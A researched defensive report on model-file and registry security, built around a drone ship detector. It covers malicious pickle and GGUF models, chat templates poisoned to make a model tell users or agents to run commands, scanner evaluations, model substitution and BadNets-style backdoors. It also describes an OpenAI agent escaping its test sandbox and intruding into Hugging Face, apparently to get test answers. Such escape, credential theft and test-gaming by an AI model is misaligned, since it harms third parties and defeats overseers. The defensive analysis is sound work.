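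Five hours later the same account uploaded a second model, which had no weights. Hugging Face's checks raised no warning. The company disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

A registry rule allowing weights only in safetensors would have blocked the first model's pickle files but not the second model, which had no weights file to reject. A stronger rule would bar any model artifact that contains Python files or settings that refer to outside code. The ship detector's network code would then be kept in the program's ordinary software repository, where engineers review changes before release. This rule would slow down teams that want to try a new public design, since someone would first have to review its code and move it into that repository.

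### Text that steers a model or its runtime

A language model receives a conversation as one piece of text. A small script called a chat template arranges the messages, marks who wrote each one and adds any standing instructions. GGUF files include this template, while models in safetensors format usually have it in a separate text file.

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026, for the Malspark project. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that 226,310 of these repositories held GGUF files. The scan found five malicious repositories, which had 2,428 downloads in total.

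Two of the five came from an account called Mir2k. Each had a Windows remote-control program hidden after the last array, where GGUF loaders do not read. The account uploaded the models on November 22 and 24 and changed their templates on November 26. The new templates instructed the model to begin every answer with a command for the user to run, which would extract and start the hidden program. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) attributes 1,946 of the downloads to these two models. People who downloaded them before November 26 got the hidden program but not the new templates.

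The other three models, from an account called timdedid, targeted AI agents that can run commands. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a false system instruction to download and run a script. The user did not see this text in the chat window.

In both campaigns, the GGUF loader worked as designed and did not run the attacker's code. A person or an agent ran that code later, after reading the model's output or input. Neither campaign required changes to the weights, so a review of the weights alone would have found nothing.

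Five repositories out of 226,310 is about one in 45,000, which suggests this attack was still rare on the hub. The scan could find only patterns its makers knew to look for, and download counts do not show how many people were affected. A defense team that takes language models from public hubs could compare each template with the original developer's version and freeze the template along with the weights.

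Safetensors would have blocked the hidden program in the form Mir2k used, because its library rejects bytes after the last array. That protection came from the 2023 audit. The library still cannot distinguish useful weights from other bytes inside an array, and Düzgün notes that researchers hid malware in the low bits of weights as early as 2021.

A template can also run code directly if the software that reads it allows this. Transformers processes templates in a restricted environment, which blocked the template attack in JFrog's case. According to infosecge, SGLang, software for serving language models, treated templates from downloaded models as trusted code, so a malicious template could run Python on the server.

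The ship detector also depends on text in its configuration file, though it has no chat template. If someone raised the confidence threshold in that file from 0.5 to 0.99, the drone would miss many ships, but every file would still load correctly.

### Errors in the parser

A parser is the part of a loader that interprets a file's bytes. Many parsers for small devices are written in C or C++, which let a program read or write outside the memory it has set aside unless the programmer checks every size. Even if the format contains no instructions, a crafted file can exploit a missing check to crash the program and, in some cases, run code.

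A common mistake is failing to check that an array's computed size fits in the space used to store it. If a program stores sizes in a single byte, which can hold values up to 255, the size of an array with 16 rows and 17 columns wraps around from 272 to 16. The program then sets aside room for 16 elements but may write 272. Real loaders use larger integers, but an attacker can choose dimensions that overflow those too.

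llama.cpp, the most widely used software for GGUF files, had such a flaw. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-33298*, certain array dimensions made it calculate far too small a size, which let a file get past its memory checks. Restricting or replacing the pickle machine does not remove this kind of risk. OSV's *CVE-2026-47750* (2026) describes an overflow in stable-diffusion.cpp, an image-generation program with its own C++ parser for pickle files, and OSV's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes memory corruption in PyTorch's restricted loader before version 2.10.0.

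Hugging Face wrote the safetensors library in Rust, a language that normally stops a program when it tries to read outside an array. Dahlgren and colleagues found a similar multiplication error in the library, but it caused a crash. They rated the code strong on memory safety and weak on arithmetic and input checking. A crash is less serious than a takeover, though it could still leave the drone without a detector.

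Other safetensors parsers may lack Rust's protection. An individual, unconfirmed report, *safetensors-cpp (syoyo) heap-buffer-overflow READ in csafetensors_get_tensor_data PoC*, describes a C parser that could read past the end of its data when a header gave inconsistent sizes. A program office that chooses safetensors for a drone also needs to know which parser the drone uses and how quickly the office can update it.

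### Which numbers the file holds

If the format is safe and the parser is sound, loading the ship detector's weights runs no code chosen by whoever wrote the file, even if the file comes from an enemy. Someone with write access to model storage can therefore no longer use a pickle to take over the test server.

The safetensors format is designed to keep a model file from running code when it is loaded, but this protection does not cover the weights. Suppose a contractor trains the same network twice, once on good images and once on images in which patrol boats are mislabeled. The two safetensors files could have identical headers and exactly the same length, and the loader would accept either. Nothing in the format shows which model an official approved.

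## How well scanners and restricted loaders work

Many teams cannot stop using pickle immediately because they depend on older models or on libraries that save only in that format. They can scan a pickle file before loading it, open it with a restricted loader, or do both.

A typical scanner reads the file's instructions without executing them and flags any imported function that appears on a denylist, a list of functions known to be dangerous. A restricted loader executes the pickle but stops with an error at any import that is not on its allowlist.

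Python and its libraries contain far too many functions for anyone to list all the dangerous ones. If a function is missing from a scanner's denylist, the scanner will still pass a file that uses it, even if the function can start another program. An allowlist avoids this problem by blocking any function that isn't on it, but it also blocks harmless models that need an unlisted function.

Some functions do not fit well on either an allowlist or a blocklist. One is `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, found that model files for YOLO11, a popular object detector, use `getattr` to fetch the method that runs the detection layer. An attacker can use the same function to reach something harmful. A tool that checks only function names must either reject all of these files or allow every use of `getattr`.

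### How common pickle files still are

Kellas and colleagues counted file formats on Hugging Face at ten points over about two years, looking only at repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories in this group contained a pickle model. The repositories that had only pickle models received more than 400 million downloads a month, and the number was still rising.

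Qin and colleagues report a newer and much lower figure. They found pickle files in 9.3% of 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, again counting only those with more than 1,000 monthly downloads. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

Pickle use may not have fallen from 44.9% to 9.3% in a year, because the later study covers only new repositories, while the earlier one includes old models that people still download. The studies also identified pickle files in different ways. Together they suggest that most developers of popular new models now choose other formats, but that older pickle models will remain in use for years. A defense contractor that starts from an established vision model may well be using one of them.

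### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch introduced its restricted loader in 2022, and programmers turn it on with `weights_only=True`. Its allowlist mostly covers what is needed to rebuild arrays of weights.

Kellas and colleagues checked how many real models PyTorch's restricted loader would refuse, using the 1,500 most popular repositories that had only pickle models. They could trace the files in 1,426 of them without loading any, and compared what each file used with PyTorch's list of allowed functions and classes. The loader would refuse at least one model in 219 of the 1,426 repositories (15.4%). The files used 36 functions and classes outside the list, many of them from major libraries such as NumPy.

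A user can add functions to PyTorch's list of allowed functions but has to work out which ones are safe. Some library developers turn the restricted loader off instead. The text-analysis library flair does this inside its own load function, because its models need functions that PyTorch does not allow. Someone who follows flair's instructions may never learn that the restricted loader is off.

### PickleBall, a separate list for each library

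PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, replaces PyTorch's single list with one for each type of model. It relies on the fact that a library's source code already shows most of what an honest model file needs. It derives the list as follows:

1. An engineer names the class of model that the library is supposed to return, such as a detector.
2. PickleBall reads the source code of that class without running it. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, the function that the method returns goes on a list of permitted imports and a list of permitted calls. Otherwise, the class itself goes on the import list only.
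3. PickleBall then does the same for related classes, such as those of the detector's layers and of the arrays inside them, until it finds no new ones.
4. When someone opens a model file, a modified pickle loader enforces both lists.

For the ship detector, the lists would include its layer classes and the function that rebuilds its arrays. They should not include a function that runs operating-system commands, because rebuilding a detector doesn't require one.

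Python programs often don't declare the type of object a variable will hold, so this analysis can overlook a class. For this reason, when a file imports something unlisted, PickleBall puts an inert placeholder in the model and raises an error only if the program tries to use the placeholder. Many files load this way because the unlisted item is a leftover training record that nobody needs.

Deriving the lists took a median of 14 seconds per library, and enforcing them made loading 1.75% slower at the median.

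Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and on 84 malicious files, 82 from Hugging Face and two that they made themselves. PickleBall loaded 201 of the benign models, or 79.8%, and blocked every malicious file. PyTorch's restricted loader also blocked every malicious file, but it loaded only 157 of the benign models.

The results were much worse for object detectors. The test included 63 models from two versions of YOLO. PyTorch's loader accepted none of them and PickleBall accepted only 19, mainly because the files and the library used different names for the same class. The ship detector could easily have this problem. Its team has only one detector to support, so they could check the missing names and add them by hand, which a public hub could not do for every model.

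PickleBall trusts the library it analyzes. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, point out that if an attacker has compromised the library, the attacker's functions will end up on the list of permitted functions. They also note that someone has to regenerate the lists after each library update. Kellas and colleagues say that an attacker might combine permitted functions into something harmful, though they knew of no attack that did so.

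### Seven tools on the same files

In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) ran several other tools on PickleBall's test files, including their own ModelShield, which loads and runs a model in an isolated process and monitors its system calls. The table combines their results with those of Kellas and colleagues.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught (of 84) | Benign models flagged or refused (of 252) |
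|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Mainly a denylist | 79 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Denylist and patterns of known flaws | 82 | 91 |
| ModelTracer | Watches loading for a few system requests | 44 | 0 |
| ModelShield | Watches loading and use for harmful behavior | 47 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | One allowlist | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | An allowlist for each library | 84 | 51 |

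ModelScan's nine misses show the weakness of a denylist. Five files used functions that were not on its list, and three fetched their harmful code only while loading. ModelScan stopped reading the remaining file too early.

The perfect scores of the two restricted loaders are less impressive than they look, because many of the 84 files are harmless demonstrations. Ali and Case found that 16 of them only print a message and that one contains no malicious code. This also explains most of ModelShield's 37 misses, since it reports a file only if it detects harmful behavior. Other files did nothing because they needed Windows or software that was missing from the test machine. The two files that Kellas and colleagues made were meant to fool scanners, not allowlists. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well PickleBall would withstand someone trying to defeat it.

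### Scanners that look beyond function names

Ohayon and colleagues' scanner, SafePickle, calculates what share of a file's instructions each type makes up, and ignores function names. If 20 of 1,000 instructions are `REDUCE`, for example, its share is 0.02. A machine-learning classifier then learns which mixes of instructions are typical of malicious files.

The researchers collected 727 pickle files from Hugging Face, converted them into readable Python code, and labeled 648 benign and 79 malicious. On files held out from training, their best classifier caught 87.5% of the malicious ones and passed 96.9% of the benign ones, taking less than a millisecond per file. It also caught nine files that the researchers had rebuilt from published work on evading scanners.

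The classifier did not generalize well to other data. It caught 93% of the malicious PickleBall files but passed only 60.8% of the benign ones, compared with 79.8% for PickleBall. In the same comparison, PickleScan caught 97% of the malicious files and passed 93% of the benign ones.

Ohayon and colleagues nevertheless rank SafePickle above PickleBall by F1 score, 81% to 76%. This score combines the share of malicious files caught with the share of alarms that are correct. SafePickle's 81% does not match their other results. Their copy of the dataset had 82 malicious and 255 benign files, so the rates above amount to about 76 correct alarms, 6 misses and 100 false alarms, which gives an F1 score of about 59%. They published their data but not their code, which is proprietary. They also left open whether an attacker could make a malicious file look harmless by changing its mix of instructions.

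DITTO, the scanner by Qin and colleagues, checks how a file uses each suspicious function. It traces the loading process without executing the risky steps, keeps the steps connected to that function, and uses a large language model to judge whether they look like the normal rebuilding of a model. In a test with 959 benign and 92 malicious files, DITTO detected all the malicious ones and wrongly flagged an average of 0.7% of the benign ones. PickleScan wrongly flagged 28.7% of the benign files it could scan.

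DITTO takes about four seconds per file, and its accuracy depends on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. Most of these were obvious demonstrations, which the model rated too leniently. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the model. DITTO withstood one such attempt, but a single preliminary test is too little evidence to rely on.

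### Malicious files that passed the checks

In January 2025, researchers at the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that the hub had not marked as unsafe. Both contained a reverse shell, code that connects to an attacker's computer and lets the attacker run commands on the victim's machine.

The attacker had packed the models in an unusual archive format, which is probably why PickleScan did not flag them. The pickle files inside were also damaged. When the researchers made a damaged file of their own, PickleScan reported an error but no dangerous function, because it checked that a file was valid before looking for threats. Python's loader does not check first, so it ran the code at the start of the file before reaching the damage.

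ReversingLabs reported the models on January 20. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed PickleScan to handle damaged files. The models may have done little harm, since PyTorch's normal load function could not open them. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* quotes one of the researchers as saying that the models looked more like a test of a new method than an active attack.

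In a similar case in March 2026, the model did load. Ali and Case found a file of about 10 kilobytes that its publisher presented as a language model, although the real weights would have taken up about 300 megabytes. The file contained a working reverse shell. It had been on Hugging Face for three days, with 108 downloads, and none of the hub's scanners had flagged it. Comparing its size with that of the real weights would have been enough to raise suspicion.

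Restricted loaders have had serious flaws too. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw that let a model file run code through PyTorch's restricted loader. The flaw affected version 2.5.1 and earlier and has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Ji'an Zhou, the researcher who discovered it, pointed out that PyTorch's own documentation treated the restricted loader as safe. Kodem's *CVE-2025-32434* reproduces his report.

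PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.6.0, which also made the restricted loader the default. The users at risk were therefore those on older versions who had turned the loader on as a precaution.

The memory error that PyTorch fixed in version 2.10.0 was another flaw in this loader that could have let a file run code. According to *CVE-2026-24747*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency knew of no attacks using it as of January 30, 2026. But fixes can take a long time to reach users. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, still lists its packaged PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0 as vulnerable.

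### False alarms when attacks are rare

A scanner with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms if very few of the files are malicious. The share of alarms that are real depends on three numbers:

share of real alarms = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of files that are malicious, s is the share of malicious files the scanner catches, and f is the share of benign files it wrongly flags.

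The Malspark scan included 226,310 repositories with GGUF files, five of which were malicious. A scanner that caught all five and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would raise about 2,263 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 450 would be real. At 15 minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need about 14 working weeks to check them all. For half of the alarms to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one benign repository in 45,000.

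Ali and Case ran four scanners on 10,000 Hugging Face models. The scanners flagged 565 models between them, and the researchers confirmed only eight of those (1.4%) as malicious.

Estimates of how many models are malicious vary with file type and with what researchers count. ModelShield found 41 malicious models among 105,000 uploaded to Hugging Face in spring 2026, or about one in 2,600. Ali and Case describe only two of these as real-world malware. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports 23 suspicious files among 77,974, or about one in 3,400.

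Frequent false alarms also teach people to ignore warnings. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 pickle files that Hugging Face had labeled "unsafe" in the popular new repositories they studied, and found nothing malicious. Most were YOLO models that used `getattr`.

### A closed registry and a capable attacker

A defense registry has far fewer models than a public hub. Suppose the ship detector's registry receives 200 new versions a year. A scanner that wrongly flags 1% of them would raise two false alarms. Even at PickleScan's false-positive rate of 28.7%, there would be about 57, or roughly one a week, and an engineer could investigate each one.

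The team can therefore set much stricter rules than Hugging Face. It knows which libraries its contractors use, so it can keep a short allowlist and stop whenever a file uses a function that isn't on it. It can also refuse all pickle files and ask contractors to resave the weights in a safer format.

Missed attacks are a bigger concern in defense pipelines. People who upload malicious files to a public hub generally want to reach many victims, and a crude file may be good enough for that. Someone who has gained write access to a military registry may need only one file to work. Ali and Case assume that attackers know how the scanners work and test their files against them before publishing. Attackers can easily do this with PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling because anyone can download them.

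A clean scan is much weaker evidence that a file is safe if an attacker could revise the file until it passed. If, for illustration, one in 200 files in the registry is malicious, and a scanner catches 90% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of benign ones, a file that passes has about a one in 2,000 chance of being malicious. But if attackers revised each malicious file until the scanner passed it, the chance is still about one in 200, almost the same as before the scan.

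Detection rates from public hubs are therefore a poor guide to how well a scanner would protect a defense registry. They measure how often the scanner catches files that strangers uploaded publicly, many of which were demonstrations. No comparable figures exist for attacks on military registries.

Watching a model run, like testing it in a sandbox, can miss code that waits for a particular input, date or type of computer, such as the one on the drone. Ali and Case acknowledge that ModelShield has this weakness.

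A restricted loader gives such an attacker fewer options. Testing a file in advance does not add functions to the allowlist, so the attacker must either find a harmful use for the permitted functions or exploit a flaw in the loader. The two PyTorch flaws show that exploiting the loader is realistic. Prompt updates are therefore very important, but disconnected networks receive them late, whether they are for the loader or for a scanner's denylist.

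The team also has to control who can turn off the loader's restrictions. If version 8 of the ship detector fails to load the day before an exercise, an engineer can make it load by changing `weights_only=True` to `weights_only=False`, but every later file will then load without restrictions too. The test server could prevent this by using a load program that engineers cannot edit. A refused file would go to a reviewer, who could find out which function it needs and why.

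## How a registry could deliver a model other than the approved one

Substitution happens when a device receives a model other than the validated one, whether by intent or by mistake, and nobody has approved the change. The substitute could be a model that an attacker trained, an old version with known faults, or a good model that testers approved for another job.

Substitution takes place after testing, so a team can compare the delivered files with a known good version. Two better-known threats to machine learning act at other times. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the training data, for instance by mislabeling patrol boats. The model is harmful before anyone tests it, so if it passes, the official approves the harmful version and every later file comparison shows a match. In an input attack, the attacker changes what the camera sees rather than the model, perhaps by painting a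 pattern on a hull that the detector misreads.

### The chain of references

The job that installs the ship detector on the drone doesn't usually contain the model. It contains a short request, such as `models:/ship-detector@approved`, and the registry finds the files in four steps:

1. The name `ship-detector` identifies a registered model.
2. The alias `approved` gives a version number, 7.
3. The record for version 7 gives a storage address.
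4. The storage system returns the bytes at that address.

Each step reads a record that a person or program wrote earlier and that someone may be able to change. If someone changes the record at one step, the later steps still work normally. For example, if someone moves an alias to version 8, it still leads to a correct address and an undamaged file.

| Link | Access needed to change it | Trace left | Check that would catch it |
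|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Write access to the installation job's settings, or an abandoned name that anyone can register | An edit in the settings' history, or a new owner for the name | A list of permitted names and owners |
| Alias | Permission to edit the registered model | A new target. The old target and the account responsible may appear only in server logs | Comparing the version number with the approval |
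| Version | Permission to copy versions into production, or to edit a job that requests a version by number | A new version record, or a changed number in the job | Comparing the version with the test report |
| Storage address | Write access to the database, or control of the location itself | A changed field, or nothing in the registry if only the location's owner changed | A list of permitted locations and their owners |
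| Bytes | Write access to the stored files | A new modification time, and an entry in the storage log if logging is on | Comparing each file's digest with the approved one |

A change at any of these links matters only if different bytes reach the drone, and comparing digests there would reveal the difference. The comparison has to use the digests of the model the official approved. If the installation program instead reads the expected digest from the registry's version record, it can miss a substitution. If someone has moved the alias to version 8, the program will fetch version 8's file and digest, and the two will match.

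An investigator who finds a mismatch needs logs from the registry, the database and the storage system to determine which link changed. These may belong to different teams.

### Three changes to the ship detector

An engineer wants to try version 8 in the harbor before its tests are finished. She moves the "approved" alias to it on Thursday and forgets to move it back. On Friday a second drone installs version 8, though nobody has altered a file or meant any harm.

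In another case, the official has withdrawn version 5 because it missed small boats at dusk, but it is still tagged "validation_status: approved". Someone edits the installation job to request version 5 by number. A check only for past approval would accept version 5, which is genuine and once passed its tests, so the drone needs a list of currently approved versions to reject it.

The label list is the easiest target. Someone with write access to storage can swap "fishing boat" and "patrol boat", as in the earlier example, without changing the model's name, alias, version number, storage address or weights. A team that records a digest only for the weights file would not detect the swap. Comparing file sizes would not help either, because swapping the two labels leaves the file the same length. To catch the swap, the team needs a manifest, which lists every file in the model artifact with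 its digest.

The person who swaps the lines needs only a text editor, whereas training a convincing substitute detector takes images, computing time and some skill.

### Flaws in registry software

Public records of software flaws, each identified by a CVE number, show that registries do not always enforce the permissions their administrators have set. The table does not account for such failures.

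In 2026, MLflow had a flaw that let users overwrite other people's model files. OSV's *CVE-2026-2651* (2026) rates its severity 9.0 out of 10. The flaw affected servers that transfer files on behalf of their users. When a user uploaded a large file in several parts, the server did not check whether the user had permission to write to the destination. An attacker needed only an ordinary account, but a victim then had to do something such as load the altered model.

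A contractor working on an unrelated model could have used this flaw to replace version 7's weights. The registry would still have shown version 7 as approved, at the same address. The entry lists version 3.10.0 as the fix but also lists 3.10.1 as affected, so a cautious administrator would install a release later than 3.10.1.

Another flaw was that MLflow shipped with a default administrator password in one of its settings files, according to *CVE-2026-2635 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database. An outsider who could reach the server could use that password to run code as the administrator. An administrator can move aliases, set tags and give other accounts permission to do the same.

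Two further MLflow flaws let people read files but not replace them. The security company SentinelOne describes one in which a user could create a version record that pointed to someone else's folder and then read the files through it. MLflow fixed this in version 3.15.0. The other let users download saved models without permission, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-33866 Detail*. An attacker with a stolen copy of version 7 could still build a substitute with the same layout or practice input attacks on the copy.

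The number of CVE records is a poor measure of whether MLflow is riskier than other registries, because more people look for flaws in popular open-source software. A defense registry that runs other software may have similar problems that nobody has published.

### A storage address that an outsider could own

Vertex AI, Google Cloud's machine-learning platform, includes a model registry. When an engineer uploads a model, Google's Python library copies the files to a storage area called a bucket, and the platform reads them from there. Hadad (2026) reported in *Pickle in the Middle* that the library chose a predictable name for the bucket and checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it. Since bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, an outsider could create the bucket first and receive the customer's upload.

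The outsider then had about 2.5 seconds to replace the model before Google's service read it, and Hadad's program could react in about 0.8 seconds. The attack required no access to the customer's account, but it worked only if the customer had not chosen a bucket and the default bucket did not yet exist.

Hadad works for Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 saw no sign that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack, according to The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026). Google added random characters to the bucket name on March 31, 2026, and an ownership check on April 15. The Hacker News adds that Google had fixed a similar flaw in another part of Vertex AI in February.

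A registry that computes a digest when the files arrive will record the substitute's digest as the correct one if the swap has already happened. The contractor should therefore compute the digests on the training server before uploading version 7 and send them to the test team by another route.

### Names that change hands

Hugging Face identifies a model by its owner's name and a title, separated by a slash. When an owner deletes the account, the name becomes available again. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that anyone could register such a name, upload a model under the old title, and receive every request that programs still sent for the original.

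If the owner deleted the account, requests fail until someone takes over the name, so users have a chance to notice. A takeover is harder to notice if the owner transferred the model to another account before deleting the old one, as might happen after one company buys another, because Hugging Face redirects old requests to the new location and they continue to work. Once a stranger registers the old name, the redirect stops and the same requests return the stranger's model.

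Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Vertex AI and on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent. Both platforms offered models from Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered some of those account names and uploaded models containing code that connected back to their computer. When they deployed these models through the platforms, they gained access to the machines serving them. On Vertex AI, this access was to a container with limited permissions. They removed the code afterwards.

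The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that requested models by names a stranger could claim. Google now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment. The researchers said in September 2025 that the general problem remained unsolved.

The main remedies are to request an exact revision of a model instead of the latest one, and to keep a checked copy in storage that the team controls. A revision's identifier is calculated from its contents, so a stranger's replacement would have a different identifier and the program's request would fail.

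This could affect the ship detector if the contractor starts from a public image model. A mirror inside the program's network might refresh that model by name every month and one month download a stranger's version, from which the engineers would then train version 8. Because the swap would happen before version 8's tests, the official might approve a model trained from the wrong base model, and the drone's digests would all match.

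### Impersonated models

An attacker can also publish a model under a new name that people might mistake for a known model's. The known model stays in place, but someone who confuses the names selects the attacker's model instead.

In September 2026, an attacker began uploading repositories to Hugging Face that posed as small test versions of Qwen2, a Chinese language model. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the company Pluto Security found 31 of them under seven accounts. The most popular one held a script instead of a model. If the user had allowed custom code, the script ran and mined cryptocurrency on the user's server. Hugging Face's scanners did not flag it.

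That repository had 28,412 downloads by October 28, but the attacker's main account had received only about $5,000, which suggests relatively few victims. After Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the first accounts, 19 more repositories appeared within days.

Popularity is not a reliable sign that a model is genuine. In May 2026, a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter with an almost identical description reached Hugging Face's list of trending models. The copy had more than 200,000 downloads and installed software that stole passwords, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026).

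In a defense registry, an impersonator would need an account that can create registered models. An engineer could easily confuse names such as `ship-detector-prod` and `ship-detector-production`, and a team might create both by accident.

### A conversion service that could alter models

Hugging Face ran a free service that converted PyTorch models to safetensors. Anyone could submit a public model. An automated account, SFconvertbot, then offered the converted file to the model's owner, who could accept it with a click.

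HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, published in February 2024, describes how a malicious model could take over Hugging Face's conversion service while being converted. The service ran the conversion script described earlier, which loads the original pickle. The same process had access to the token for the service's bot. An attacker could have used this token, a kind of password for programs, to send altered models to any repository on the hub under the bot's name.

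The researchers also built an imitation of the service in their own account. In it, code from one request was still active when the next arrived, so an attacker could probably have altered other people's models as the real service converted them. The researchers did not take the bot's token and reported no models altered this way. The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and Google and Microsoft were among the owners who accepted them.

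An owner who requests a conversion expects a file with different bytes, so a mismatch with the original's digest raises no suspicion. People also trusted the bot because it belonged to Hugging Face and offered a security improvement. An owner could have checked the bot's work by comparing the weights in the two files array by array, since this kind of conversion repackages the weights without changing them. To do so, the owner would have needed to load the original with a restricted loader on a separate machine.

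A defense pipeline may have its own conversion service, whose account can write to the production registry. The account needs permission to write the converted version 7, but not to write to any other model. Like the test worker, the service should use a fresh machine for each model.

### Stolen credentials and the July 2026 intrusion

Someone with a stolen publishing token can replace a model without exploiting a flaw in the registry. The registry treats the thief as the token's owner and records the change under the owner's name. Gülen (2024) reported in *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* that in 2024 Hugging Face detected unauthorized access to secrets stored on Spaces, its service for hosting small applications.

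Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an AI agent had entered part of the company's production systems earlier that month. It got in through the servers that process uploaded datasets, where a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses to run code on one server. The agent then collected passwords for cloud services and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

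OpenAI was testing how well its agent could find and exploit software flaws. The agent broke out of its test environment and probably attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test, according to Hugging Face's later timeline (quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Investigators recovered about 17,600 of its actions over four and a half days. One of the credentials involved was shared and had full administrator rights, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

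Hugging Face found no evidence that the agent had altered any public model, dataset or Space. It also checked its published software packages and found them clean. According to the later timeline, the only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets that appeared to be related to the test.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that a search that finds no unauthorized package does not prove that the intruder had no write access. The agent was apparently looking for answers and had no obvious reason to change a model, so its restraint is little evidence of what a hostile intruder with the same access would do.

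Users who had saved a model's digest before July 9 could download the model again and compare its digest with the saved one, but users who had only the model's name had to rely on the company's investigation.

### How likely is this in defense?

There appears to be no public case of someone substituting a model in a military registry. Every incident above comes from a public hub or a commercial platform. That absence is weak evidence that no substitution has happened, because armed forces would probably classify one, and a program that never compares digests might not notice it.

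Isolating the network from outside connections removes some of these routes, because a stranger cannot register an abandoned name or create a misleading bucket there. An attacker has to get in through a person, a drive or an imported file.

Isolated networks still need a way to bring in software, and an attacker can exploit it. In the July intrusion, the agent escaped OpenAI's test environment through a previously unknown flaw in the proxy it used to fetch software packages. Willison (2026) identifies the proxy as Artifactory, a widely used product for storing packages. A network whose only connection is a hand-carried drive would be harder to escape or enter.

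Security clearances reduce the number of people likely to abuse their access, but they protect less against stolen passwords or a contractor's infected laptop. They also help less when the registry has a flaw like the one in MLflow's uploads, because any cleared person with an ordinary account on any project could then overwrite the ship detector.

Logs discourage insiders and help investigators, as long as each person has a separate account. If five engineers share the training job's password, the log may show that the job's account moved the alias at 2 a.m. but not which engineer did it. Someone also has to read the logs in time. Hugging Face had automated detection, yet the agent was active for days. The company has since changed its alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

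The opportunistic attacks common on public hubs seem unlikely to reach a well-isolated defense registry. Substitution by an insider, or by someone using an insider's account, is more plausible, but nobody has published the figures needed to estimate how often it happens.

Honest mistakes are probably more common than deliberate substitution. Suppose a program installs models 200 times a year and staff pick the wrong version once in every 1,000 installations. The chance of at least one wrong model in a year is then 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Comparing digests would catch these mistakes as well as an attacker's substitute, so the check is worthwhile even for a program that doesn't expect a skilled attacker.

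A program can also make substitution harder by separating duties. The ship detector's training job needs to register new versions, but not to control which version the drones install. In MLflow, one permission may cover both actions, so the team could keep production models under a separate name that the training job cannot write to. The team could also require two people from different organizations to move the production alias. It should also keep the approved digests where the storage and database administrators have no write access.

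## What a substituted model could do, and whether tests would notice

A substitute for the ship detector could be a much worse model, an older approved version, or a model with a backdoor. A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. Tests would probably expose a much worse model and might expose an older version, but they could easily miss a backdoor.

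### Worse, older or backdoored

A plainly worse model makes more mistakes on ordinary images. Suppose version 7 finds 90 of every 100 ships and the substitute finds 70. In a test with 100 ships, version 7's score would typically vary by about three ships above or below 90 by chance, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for a score of 70. Even without a test, operators might notice the drone missing ships that they can see.

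An older approved model is harder to spot. Version 5, which missed small boats at dusk, may do as well as version 7 in daylight, so a crew that tests it at noon could find nothing wrong. Anyone who knows why the official withdrew it could send a small boat past the drone at dusk. The program already has the images that exposed the fault, and adding them to every later test would catch version 5 if someone substituted it for version 7.

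A model with a backdoor behaves like version 7 on almost every image. It might misclassify a patrol boat as a fishing boat only when the hull carries a particular marking, so the drone could work normally for months until someone paints that marking on a boat. An input attack can also use a painted hull, but it has to exploit a weakness version 7 already has, while a backdoor is a weakness the attacker adds in advance.

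### Backdoors in the weights

A neural network learns whatever patterns its training images contain. If images with a certain mark always carry a false label, the network learns to associate the mark with that label along with learning its real task, and the same weights store both.

*BadNets* (2017), an early demonstration of backdoored models, trained detectors to find stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs, using a dataset of 8,612 images. The triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. On ordinary images, the yellow-square detector averaged 89.3% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. It classified stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time. It also identified a real stop sign, photographed with a yellow note stuck to it, as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

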